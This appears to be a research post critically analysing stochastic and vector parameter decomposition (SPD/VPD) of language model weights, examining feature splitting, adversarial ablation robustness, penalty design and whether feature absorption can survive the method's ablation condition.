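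| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| VPD, read vectors V | 0.52 |
| VPD, write vectors U | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD write vectors before training | 0.13 |
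| VPD rank-one pieces before training | 0.01 |

Two VPD runs of the same size have an average best similarity of 0.48 for U, just below the cutoff for a match, so many subcomponents presumably have no match in another run and therefore can't have two. It would help to know what share of the subcomponents with at least one match have two. If a third of all subcomponents have at least one, for instance, that share would be about 8%, still far below the transcoder's 57%.

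Even with the percentage corrected, the test can miss splitting when a mechanism has many dimensions. For example, two runs could each correctly divide the toy model's rank-50 output matrix into 50 perpendicular pieces but choose different directions. If those directions were unrelated, a typical piece in one run would have a best similarity of only about 0.35 with the pieces in the other. If another run wrongly divided the matrix into 100 pieces with random directions, the best similarity would still be just under 0.4, and the test would find almost no double matches even though the number of pieces had doubled.

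A better control would compare a small and a large transcoder trained on the model's final output, as VPD is. The transcoders in the matching test were trained layer by layer, which produces the most consistent latents. Transcoders trained on the final output match each other about as poorly as VPD's vectors do. VPD's low figure would be very weak evidence if the small and large transcoders also produced few double matches, but much more convincing if they produced many.

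The same table suggests that VPD's low similarity score, 0.28 against the transcoder's 0.81, is partly a result of how similarity is calculated. The similarity of two rank-one pieces is the similarity of their U vectors multiplied by that of their V vectors. The vectors' average scores of 0.48 and 0.52 multiply to about 0.25, so the score for whole pieces is bound to be lower. The 0.28 is also far above the 0.01 that the pieces score before training. Comparing 0.48 with 0.81 is fairer, and training on the final output seems to account for much of that gap. Grouping the subcomponents into larger components before comparing them gave a score of 0.32.

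VPD finds a similar number of components in each run, but the components often differ. If each run were finding one fixed set of mechanisms, we would expect the runs to agree more. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions, and they care more about whether the components are faithful to the network's computation than whether they match across runs.

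Work on sparse autoencoders offers a milder explanation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that many latents change between seeds mainly because training mixes directions within a shared subspace. Even when individual latents were unstable, the main directions of a group of latents from one run approximated the corresponding groups in other runs well. If VPD behaves the same way, its runs may recover the same mechanisms and differ only in how they divide those with several dimensions. Comparing subspaces between VPD runs would test this, and would also be a better check for splitting than matching individual vectors.

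### Other transformers

Almost all the evidence from language models comes from the people who developed the method. The closest to outside work is *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025), which applied SPD to two transformers. But Christensen and Smith contributed to the SPD team's code and thank the team for frequent discussions.

The first network has two attention layers and no MLP blocks. It reads a sequence in which a special token appears twice, the second time at the end, and has to output the token that followed the first appearance. This takes two steps. The first layer marks the token after the special one, and the second layer looks up the marked token and copies it.

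SPD could use 100 subcomponents in each of the six query, key and value matrices. It used one in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, the second layer's value matrix. Christensen and Smith think this matrix needs more because it has to carry the identity of any one of 128 tokens. The subcomponents fit the expected two-step solution, and the total of 16 out of 600 is another case of SPD leaving most of the available subcomponents unused. The decomposed network's final answers were almost identical to the original's, but its attention pattern in the first layer was noticeably different.

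Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They allowed 768 subcomponents in each weight matrix and found 96 active ones in the whole model. This is weak evidence about splitting, since two sentences use only a tiny part of the network. With so little data, a decomposition can also introduce mechanisms that the original network doesn't use. Training often built a shortcut in the last layer from pieces that the original network did not need for these sentences, which let the earlier layers stay nearly empty. Christensen and Smith reduced the problem by replacing only a random subset of the layers at a time, so that a shortcut in one layer could not rely on the others.

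They did not vary the number of subcomponents in either network, and no outside group appears to have repeated the capacity sweep, although the code is public. The most informative repeat would start with fewer subcomponents than VPD normally uses and count the attention and MLP matrices separately.

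## Is the ablation condition met, and what sets how finely the weights are cut?

The number of alive subcomponents in VPD stayed flat as the total number allowed grew. The theoretical argument explains this only if the unimportant subcomponents in the trained decomposition can be removed in any combination.

Simple removals do fairly little damage, but masks chosen to do damage are a much harder test. The original language model has a loss of 2.71. Bushnaq and colleagues measured a loss of 2.84 with random masks, and 2.94 when they completely removed the leftover Δ and every unimportant subcomponent. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

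### How the adversary searches

In the mask g + (1 − g)r, the adversary controls only r, which must stay between 0 and 1. It runs the network with the current masks and calculates how a small change in each r would affect the KL divergence from the original output. This divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions agree exactly. The adversary then moves each r in the direction that increases the divergence, resets any value outside the range to the nearest limit, and repeats.

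During training, the adversary keeps separate values of r for each of the 64 × 512 token positions in a batch. It makes three such updates per batch and carries the values over to the next batch, which contains new text. Each update moves r by roughly 0.01, so crossing the whole range takes about 33 batches. By then the position has held about 33 different texts, which makes it hard for the adversary to exploit the details of any one of them.

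For evaluation, the team starts the search afresh, uses the same r for a subcomponent across a batch of 128 texts, and allows many more steps:

| Search steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A network that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of about 8. After 20 steps of the adversary's search, the model's text still makes some sense. Somewhere between 80 and 160 steps, the adversary finds masks under which the model does far worse than this uniform guess, because it gives high probability to wrong tokens. All of these masks remove only pieces that the decomposition marks as unimportant. Shi and colleagues say the ablation requirement is only partially satisfied, which seems right.

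### Is full robustness too much to ask?

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness is too strict, because an adversary can add up the harmless noise from inactive circuits in superposition. Such small errors are normal. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, for example, constructs a one-layer MLP that only approximately computes the AND of every pair of features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat unwanted connections of this kind as a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole.

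The accumulated noise can be large. Suppose 10,000 inactive pieces each add +1 or −1 at random. Most of this normally cancels, leaving a total of around 100 in size. But an adversary who can choose the masks for a single text can keep only the positive contributions, which total about 5,000.

This is a good argument against demanding robustness to masks tuned to one text. It explains the table less convincingly, because the masks used there had to work on 128 texts at once. If the noise in the example is independent from text to text, the best shared masks shift the output by only about 350 on average. That is still more than the ordinary shift of 100, and a real network can amplify small errors from one layer to the next, so noise may account for part of the damage. But sharing the masks was meant to make the adversary rely on systematic flaws, and the divergence still reached 40.

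One could check this by finding harmful masks on one batch and applying them to fresh texts. If the divergence became low again, the masks were mostly fitted to noise, but if it stayed high, the decomposition has flaws that affect many inputs. The published table does not include this comparison.

The team doesn't rely on the noise argument either. It suspects that substantially more robustness is achievable, and it calls its own search method relatively primitive. A better search would probably find the harmful masks in fewer steps, so the table may overstate the decomposition's robustness. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey reached an adversarial divergence of 0.45 when they decomposed only the parts of the same model that process CSS, the language that sets the layout of web pages. This took about 7% of the computing power of the full decomposition. Robustness is presumably easier to get on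 such narrow text, but the result suggests that the full decomposition has not reached a hard limit.

### What is left of the "in principle" claim

If the ablation condition is fully met, a linear layer whose inputs fill the space cannot split into extra pieces. The trained decomposition meets a weaker condition, so that guarantee doesn't apply to it. This doesn't mean that it splits, since the harmful masks could come from noise or from interference between good pieces.

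Some kinds of splitting are still very unlikely, since random masks alone would expose the eight-piece version of the copying layer. But a limited adversary can miss cancellation spread thinly over hundreds of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a practical standard, robustness to the ablations that researchers would actually perform. That may be enough for editing a model, but it doesn't help much with this problem, because whether a split survives training depends on the adversary used in training. Masks that only a longer search would find don't affect the pieces as they form.

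Imperfect adversarial training still seems useful. Bushnaq and colleagues found that adversarial ablation mattered for identifying which subcomponents the model actually needed to produce particular outputs.

The evidence is worse outside the team's own model. Cao and colleagues applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models (GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B). They picked a feature of the matrix's output, deleted the subcomponents that affected it most, and compared the change in that feature with the change in all the others. They divided the result by the same measure for an equal number of randomly chosen subcomponents, so a score of 1 means no better than random. VPD scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, while Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties each weight piece to an activation feature, scored between 2.7 and 6.7.

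VPD's subcomponents were also hard to interpret. In one test, a language model had to spot which of five examples came from a different subcomponent, where random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. It succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-2 but 20% and 22% on the two larger models. Adding VPD's ablation losses to a transcoder generally made the transcoder worse.

The conditions were not ideal for VPD. Cao and colleagues trained it on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion in the original run, and found that its sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the strength of this penalty is among the most sensitive settings. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting it automatically, and their conclusions held. The deletion test also differs slightly from the ablation condition, because it looks at features next to the matrix, while the condition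 concerns the model's final output. I think the results are evidence that VPD does not yet transfer easily to larger models, but we can learn little from them about how finely a successful run divides the weights.

 That is a separate question, and it depends on more than the ablation condition.

### Pieces that are too coarse

A low count of subcomponents is good only if each one does a single job, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some did two. For some subcomponents, the dot product of the read vector with the input was strongly positive in one kind of context and strongly negative in another, and the subcomponent seemed to take part in an unrelated computation in each.

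The post *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes an extreme case, in which one network stores many circuits but runs only one at a time. Each layer consists of blocks of neurons. The data start in one block, move to a second, and then alternate between the two, while a large negative bias switches off all the other blocks. Each pair of blocks has its own connecting weights and can hold a different circuit, so eight blocks give 8 × 8 = 64 circuits. The inactive circuits contribute exactly nothing, so there is no noise for an adversary to add up.

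In the simplest version, a block is one neuron and the weights between two layers form an 8-by-8 table with one circuit in each cell. The correct decomposition has 64 pieces, one for each cell. But a row of the table is also a matrix of rank one, so eight pieces, one for each row, can cover all 64 circuits. Whichever circuit is running, exactly one piece is important in either decomposition. The importance penalty is therefore the same for both, and both pass the ablation test. Nothing in the method as described so far favours 64 pieces over eight.

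### A penalty that rewards splitting

The frequency penalty is there to break up such pieces. If a subcomponent has importance 1 at s positions in a batch and 0 elsewhere, the two penalties together charge it

s + ½ · s · log₂(1 + s)

before an overall scaling. The first term is the importance penalty, and the ½ is the weight that the team gave the frequency penalty. Because of the logarithm, each use costs more when the piece is used often. The table shows the total charge for 1,024 uses, divided evenly among different numbers of pieces that are never needed together:

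| Pieces | Uses per piece | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 6,145 |
| 2 | 512 | 5,633 |
| 8 | 128 | 4,614 |

Splitting one piece in two saves about 8%, and separating the eight circuits in a row of the ping-pong table saves about 25%. These figures use realistic frequencies. The average alive subcomponent is important at about 670 of the 32,768 positions in a batch.

The team's theoretical reason for the formula is that a piece used more often has to be stored more precisely, because any error in it does damage more often. The number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often the piece is used. The team also says they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error.

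Splitting a piece with 1,024 uses no longer lowers the penalty once both halves are important at more than about 8% of the positions where it is used. The penalty also creates little pressure to separate mechanisms so rare that a batch seldom contains both, because it only counts uses within a batch.

The formula doesn't distinguish two unrelated circuits from two uses of the same one. Take the earlier example in which p stands for "starts with L", c₁ for lowercase and c₂ for uppercase, and half the inputs are p + c₁ and half are p + c₂. Suppose the network has a mechanism that reads only p and ignores case. A single piece with read vector p describes it exactly. But so do two pieces that share its write vector and have these read vectors:

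V₁ = ½(p + c₁ − c₂)

V₂ = ½(p − c₁ + c₂)

| Input | Single piece reads | V₁ reads | V₂ reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| p + c₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| p + c₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

V₁ and V₂ add up to p, so the pieces sum to the original weights. On each input, one piece reads 0 and ablating it has no effect, so the ablation condition is met exactly. The importance penalty is the same as before and the frequency penalty is lower. The split therefore has a lower VPD loss, although the network processes the two cases the same way. This is the kind of feature splitting that VPD is supposed to exclude, and a stronger adversary would not prevent it.

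One mechanism can be split only into as many pieces as there are linearly independent kinds of input, so a matrix with 768 inputs allows at most 768. Real activations also vary too much to separate cleanly into these kinds. On the input p + 0.8c₁ + 0.2c₂, V₁ reads 0.8 and V₂ reads 0.2, so removing either piece changes the output. The more the inputs vary in this way, the more often both pieces are important and the less the split saves.

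The pressure to split is also fairly weak in the 67-million-parameter model. With the team's settings and 205 important subcomponents per token, splitting every piece cleanly in two would lower the total loss by at most about 0.02. If the split also raised the adversarial divergence by more than about 0.04, the total loss would rise instead. That threshold is small compared with the divergence of 0.57 at the end of training, so only splits that do almost no harm would lower the total loss.

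This is consistent with the flat count in the capacity sweep. The reward for splitting is the same with 20,000 available subcomponents as with 150,000, so training can settle at the same count in both cases. But that count depends partly on the frequency penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting the penalty too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each doing several jobs. A sweep over the penalty would show how much the count changes, and would be as informative as the capacity sweep.

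### Narrower data, fewer pieces

The choice of text also affects how finely the weights are cut. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same language model for just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and found 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 on those prompts.

Part of the reason is that subcomponents merge when the data don't require separate ones. Suppose two subcomponents of a matrix are always active together on the chosen prompts, and their read vectors always give the same two numbers, a and b. Their joint output is then always aU₁ + bU₂. A single subcomponent can write this vector and incur half the importance penalty. On more varied text, a and b would change independently, and one subcomponent would no longer be enough.

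Vigouroux and Sharkey advise choosing data that separate the components at the desired level of detail. This is sensible for studying one behaviour, but it means that the researcher's choice of data determines how finely the weights are cut. Using the model's whole training distribution for a full decomposition is also such a choice, though a less visible one.

### From subcomponents to components

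All the counts so far are of rank-one subcomponents, so the number of full components also depends on how researchers group them.

In the grouping procedure that Bushnaq and colleagues use, a group counts as important wherever at least one of its members is important. With k groups, each use of a group adds log₂ k bits to the description to identify the group, plus α times its rank to describe its contents. The algorithm picks each merge partly at random from the few that give the shortest description, to avoid getting stuck. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

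For example, suppose two subcomponents among 10,000 groups are each important at 1,000 positions, and both are important at 500 of those. Naming a group takes about 13.3 bits. If the subcomponents stay separate, there are 2,000 uses of rank one, which take 26,575 + 2,000α bits. If they are merged, there are 1,500 uses of rank two, which take 19,932 + 3,000α bits. Merging therefore gives a shorter description when α is below about 6.6. If both are important at 900 positions instead of 500, that limit rises to about 60.

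At α = 10 the first pair stays separate and the second merges into one component, while at α = 5 both pairs merge. The data don't determine α, so the same subcomponents from a single trained decomposition can form different numbers of components.

The algorithm also considers only subcomponents that are important at the same token position. Attention often involves one subcomponent at an earlier token and another at a later one, and the algorithm would not group these no matter how reliably they work together.

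Grouping by joint use seems reasonable. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared ten ways of measuring which subcomponents belong together. On 20 decompositions of toy models, joint importance scored 0.99 out of 1 for recovering the known mechanisms, while the best gradient-based measure scored 0.25. But the toy test supplied the correct number of groups. For the 67-million-parameter model, where nobody knows that number, Mayner tried a preset list of sizes and used 1,024 because it gave the best results on validation text.

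## Does the argument cover absorption?

Feature absorption doesn't change the number of parts, so the flat count in the capacity sweep is no evidence against it.

In the SPD and VPD papers, Bushnaq and colleagues do not appear to treat absorption separately from splitting. The SPD paper cites Chanin and colleagues, who introduced the term "absorption", as a source on feature splitting. Christensen and Smith list absorption among their reasons for decomposing weights rather than activations, but they do not look for it in their own decompositions. Nobody appears to have published a test of absorption in weight components, either on a first-letter task or on a toy model in which one feature implies another, so for now the question has to be worked out theoretically.

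### A parent and a child in one matrix

The following derivation is new and does not come from any of the papers. It takes p ("starts with S") and c ("is the word *short*") from the SAE example, where every input is either p or p + c. A matrix W reads p and writes a, and also reads c and writes b:

W = a pᵀ + b cᵀ

The obvious decomposition has the two pieces in this formula. It needs only the first piece on p, and both on p + c.

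But the same matrix is also equal to

W = a(p − c)ᵀ + (a + b)cᵀ

because the two terms containing a cᵀ cancel. These are again two rank-one pieces:

| Input | a pᵀ gives | b cᵀ gives | a(p − c)ᵀ gives | (a + b)cᵀ gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | a | 0 | a | 0 |
| p + c | a | b | 0 | a + b |

The second decomposition shows absorption, because the parent piece outputs nothing on "short" and the child piece writes the parent's output along with its own. The read vectors p − c and c are the same as the absorbed SAE's encoder directions.

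The copying layer gives a version with numbers. Let p and a be (1, 0), and let c and b be (0, 1), so that W is the identity:

```
W            parent       child
[ 1  0 ]  =  [ 1 -1 ]  +  [ 0  1 ]
[ 0  1 ]     [ 0  0 ]     [ 0  1 ]
```

On the input (1, 0), the parent piece gives (1, 0) and the child piece gives nothing. On (1, 1), the parent piece gives nothing and the child piece gives (1, 1).

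This decomposition passes every test in VPD. The pieces add up to W, so the leftover Δ is zero. The idle piece outputs zero, so multiplying it by any mask between 0 and 1 changes nothing, and an adversary could not find a harmful mask. The absorbed decomposition also uses fewer pieces on average. If a fraction q of the inputs contain the child, it uses 1 piece per input, while the obvious decomposition uses 1 + q.

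The frequency penalty adds to the absorbed decomposition's advantage, because its parent piece is important less often. Suppose 1,024 positions in a batch contain a word starting with S, and 128 of those contain "short". Before scaling, the importance and frequency penalties add up to about 6,721 for the obvious decomposition and 5,867 for the absorbed one, which is 13% lower. With exact reconstruction in both cases, the absorbed decomposition has the lower VPD loss.

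So the any-combination requirement does not exclude absorption. It ruled out the eight-piece split of the copying layer because the idle pieces there responded to the input. Here the idle parent piece does not respond, because it reads p − c, which is orthogonal to the input p + c. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe reading a direction orthogonal to the current activations as an ordinary way for parameters to go unused.

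A simpler importance predictor would not help either. In SPD, the predictor for each subcomponent takes only one number as input, the dot product of the subcomponent's read vector with the input. For the absorbed subcomponents, this number is 1 when the subcomponent is needed and 0 when it isn't, so even a very simple predictor could get it right. The later grouping step can't undo the absorption, because it merges subcomponents that are important on the same inputs, and these two never are.

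### More than two kinds of input

The construction works for any set of inputs that lie along linearly independent directions, meaning that none of the directions is a weighted sum of the others. Call them x₁ to xₙ. Linear algebra then guarantees a *dual basis*, a set of vectors v₁ to vₙ such that

vᵢ · xⱼ = 1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise

Use these as read vectors, and let each piece write whatever W outputs on its own input:

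piece i = (W xᵢ) vᵢᵀ

On the input xⱼ, piece j produces the correct output and every other piece produces zero. So the pieces satisfy the ablation requirement exactly, and L0 is 1. If the inputs do not span the whole space, W may have a part that outputs zero on every input. Extra pieces can hold that part, and they never count as important. With x₁ = p and x₂ = p + c, the dual vectors are p − c and c, so the pieces are again the absorbed ones.

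A parent with many children works the same way. If the inputs are p and p + c₁ to p + cₘ, with all the directions at right angles, the parent piece reads

p − c₁ − c₂ − … − cₘ

and each child piece writes the parent's output as well as its own. The parent piece then covers only the words that have no piece of their own. If two children occur at once, it reads −1 and subtracts the copy of a that they have written twice. This takes three pieces, the same number as the obvious decomposition, so such inputs remove the saving without adding a cost.

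Whether this counts as absorption or splitting depends on the rank of W. In the parent-child example, W has rank two and there are two kinds of input, so there are still two pieces and only their roles change. If W reads only p, its rank is one, but the construction still gives one piece for each kind of input. A mechanism that ignores case could split this way into a lowercase piece and an uppercase piece. In that example, only the frequency penalty favoured the split. When W has higher rank, the importance penalty can favour the dual basis too.

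The post *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* also argues that a d-dimensional linear map should remain one component, but this argument needs qualifying when each input lies along one of d independent directions. In that case, d components can add up exactly to the weights with only one in use at a time.

A set of feature directions has a dual basis only if the directions are linearly independent, and a space with d dimensions holds at most d such directions. The main toy test of splitting exceeded that limit. Its copying layer received five feature directions in two dimensions, or 40 in ten, so the full set had no dual basis. SPD's correct answer there is evidence against splitting when directions outnumber dimensions, but the test doesn't cover cases where a dual basis exists.

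The toy model that SPD split into one piece per feature was below the ceiling, with 100 feature directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. In the online discussion of the SPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, a reader pointed out that any 100 linearly independent vectors allow such a split, because each rank-one piece can respond to one vector without interference from the others. But the features in this model occur independently, and absorption requires a feature that occurs only alongside another. None of the published toy models appears to include such a feature.

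The language model also has fewer pieces than the ceiling. Each layer has five matrices with 768 inputs and one with 3,072, so it could have up to 6,912 pieces if each matrix used only one at a time. VPD kept between 848 and 3,709 alive per layer. It needed about 8.5 per matrix on each token, so it has not divided whole matrices into pieces used one at a time. These figures are still consistent with absorption between particular parents and children.

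### When the saving disappears

So far, the parent and child have always appeared at full strength. Suppose instead that the input is sp + tc, where s and t are their strengths. The absorbed parent piece then reads s − t, and removing it loses a(s − t). If s and t vary separately, this amount is rarely zero, so the parent piece becomes important again.

How quickly this happens depends on the importance penalty. Suppose a has length 1, the loss is the squared error under the worst permitted mask, and each unit of importance costs 0.01. The best importance for the parent piece on an input with the child is then

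g = 1 − 0.005/(s − t)²

or 0 if this is negative.

| Difference between s and t | Importance of the parent piece |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 |

In the obvious decomposition, the parent piece would have an importance of about 0.995 on the same inputs when s is 1. The parent piece is therefore fully absorbed when variations are small, partly absorbed when they are moderate, and restored when they are large.

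SAEs behave similarly. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post on artificial data, attributes partial absorption to a merged latent's inability to adjust the strengths of its two features separately, so the parent latent activates weakly to correct the total. The absorbed parent piece in W makes the same correction, but it can also subtract, which a latent with a ReLU cannot do.

A child that sometimes appears alone is another obstacle. On the input c, the absorbed parent piece reads −1 and writes −a, while the child piece writes a + b. The sum is b, as it should be, but it takes both pieces. There is also a third decomposition, with pieces (a + b)pᵀ and b(c − p)ᵀ, in which the parent absorbs the child's output. The number of pieces needed is as follows:

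| Read vectors | Input p | Input p + c | Input c |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| p − c and c | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| p and c − p | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each decomposition uses two pieces on one kind of input and one piece on the others. The importance penalty is lowest for the decomposition that uses two pieces on the rarest kind, so the obvious decomposition has the lowest penalty only if p + c is the rarest of the three.

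In toy models with sparse, independent features, two features normally appear separately more often than together. If each occurs on 5% of inputs, each appears without the other on 4.75% and they appear together on only 0.25%. In a hierarchy, the child usually or always appears with the parent. The nesting doesn't have to be strict for absorption to be favored. If the parent often appears alone, absorption is sparser whenever the child occurs with the parent more often than without it.

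A reply in the online discussion of VPD by Bushnaq and colleagues mentions the related problem that the method may not separate circuits that are always used together. A parent often occurs without its child, but the calculation shows that a one-way dependence is enough to change the preferred decomposition.

Absorption is harder in weights than in an SAE because a weight piece has no threshold. An SAE latent has a ReLU or a similar function that turns small and negative readings into exact zeros. A weight piece is linear, so it outputs zero only when its read vector is exactly orthogonal to the input. Real activations contain many unrelated features, and even an idle piece picks up some of them.

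Suppose this unrelated activity has a standard deviation of 0.05 along every direction. A parent piece that reads p − c picks up about 0.07, which might be small enough to ignore. If the piece has lost 100 children, its read vector is about ten times as long as p and it picks up 0.5, half of what the parent feature itself contributes, so it would seldom be safe to remove. A weight piece would therefore probably lose only a few common children this way, whereas an SAE latent for S can miss hundreds of words.

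Similar inputs cause the same difficulty. If two inputs of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.9, each dual vector has length 2.3, and at 0.99 the length is 7.1. Separating near-identical inputs therefore amplifies everything else in the activations. The ablation requirement forces an idle piece to have almost no effect without the help of a threshold, which restricts absorption here but doesn't rule it out.

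### Are the two decompositions equally good?

Defenders of weight decomposition can reasonably reply that both decompositions compute the same outputs on p and p + c, and that nothing in W marks either as the real one. *Looking for Feature Absorption Automatically*, a post on SAEs, likewise describes absorption as a reparametrization of the features rather than a computation on them. If "short" never occurs without its initial S, a network doesn't need to separate the two, and a piece that handles the whole word may be a good description.

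An input outside the training data can distinguish the two descriptions. On (0, 1), which is the child without the parent, the copying layer returns (0, 1). The obvious child piece alone also returns (0, 1), but the absorbed child piece alone returns (1, 1) because it always adds the parent. The absorbed child piece also differs from the layer when the parent is unusually strong. On (2, 1), the layer returns (2, 1), while the absorbed child piece alone returns (1, 1).

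Both decompositions give the right answer when all their pieces are present, since both add up to W. The error appears when a researcher explains the new input with only the child piece, because that explanation worked on "short". The importance predictor might mark the parent piece as important for the new input too, but training on p and p + c does not train it to do so.

The input "short" without an S matters even if it is unrealistic, because one purpose of the method is to predict behaviour on new data. Bushnaq and colleagues criticize activation-based methods partly because it is hard to predict from them how a network will behave on a distribution other than the one studied.

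The two decompositions agree on every training input, but the choice between them matters in practice because the same edit can give different outputs, even on ordinary inputs. Suppose a researcher deletes the parent piece to remove the model's information about words starting with S. In the obvious decomposition, the output on "short" changes from a + b to b. In the absorbed one, it stays at a + b, so the edit fails on this word. Deleting the child piece in the absorbed decomposition removes too much, because it takes out the information about the starting S along with the information specific to "short".

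The rest of the network may also favour one of the two decompositions. If a later matrix reads the direction a to identify first letters, regardless of the word, then the obvious decomposition has one piece that supplies a, and the absorbed one has two. *Looking for Feature Absorption Automatically* proposes using such shared effects to detect absorption in SAEs, by looking for two latents whose removal changes the same latents in a nearby SAE. The same test should work on weights, where the absorbed pieces write a and a + b. If a and b are at right angles and equally long, the absorbed pieces' outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0 for the obvious pieces, which write a and b.

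The pieces also differ in size. In the copying layer, the squared entries of the obvious pieces add up to 2 and those of the absorbed pieces to 4. The VPD loss penalizes the size of Δ but not the sizes of the subcomponents, so this difference does not affect the loss. APD's simplicity penalty was based on the singular values of its components and would have reflected it. Adding a size penalty to VPD might discourage absorption, but it would have to outweigh the reduction in importance that absorption brings.

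### What a test would look like

Two of the subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues describe offer mild evidence against absorption. In layer 1 of the language model, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens. They are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively, so more specific subcomponents have not replaced them on many tokens. But this mechanism's strength varies from token to token, and absorption is least likely for mechanisms of that kind.

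Two other key subcomponents in the same layer are a more natural place to look for absorption. Number 485 activates on words that predict forms of "to be", such as "there" and "it", and number 218 activates on "it". Number 485 resembles a parent feature and 218 its child, and 485 apparently still activates on "it". However, the query subcomponent they both interact with activates on only some of the verbs one might expect. Absorption could cause this gap, but the mechanism could also really be that narrow.

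Checking these cases requires measuring a subcomponent's causal importance and its local activation, which Bushnaq and colleagues define as the dot product of V with the input, multiplied by the length of U. An absorbed parent piece scores near zero on both.

A parent can also have zero importance while its local activation is high. This can happen when a general piece and a specific piece both push the output towards the same answer and either is enough, because ablation then requires only one of them to be marked important. In the earlier batch, marking the specific piece on the 128 shared positions gives a combined penalty of 5,867, compared with 6,145 for marking the general piece everywhere. The general piece would therefore seem to have a gap on those positions, although the network still runs it there. A test based only on importance would not distinguish this from the rewriting of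 W.

Some existing measures could mislead in the other direction. Cao and colleagues score the diversity of weight components by how much their sets of active tokens overlap, and treat low overlap as a sign of less redundancy. A parent active on 1,024 tokens and a child active on 128 of them have an overlap of 0.125. If the child absorbs the parent on those 128 tokens, the overlap falls to zero and the score improves. Their method may also be especially prone to absorption, because it uses the latents of a sparse autoencoder, trained jointly with the components, to determine when each component is active. A gap in a latent therefore becomes a gap in the corresponding component.

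The first-letter benchmark could be adapted to weight pieces fairly directly. In the version that Dalili and Mahdavi use, a word counts as fully absorbed if all the main latents for its letter have activations below 10⁻⁸ and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation vector's component along the probe for that letter. For a weight piece, the corresponding contribution is V · x times the dot product of U and a probe trained on the matrix's output. The activation threshold would have to be much looser, because V · x is almost never exactly zero for a linear piece.

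A toy test would be simpler and come closer to settling the theoretical point. One could train the copying layer on features where one implies another, run SPD or VPD with a few spare subcomponents, and check whether the parent's read vector is p or p − c. Varying the strengths of the two features and the share of inputs on which the child appears alone would show how far the calculated limits hold after training.
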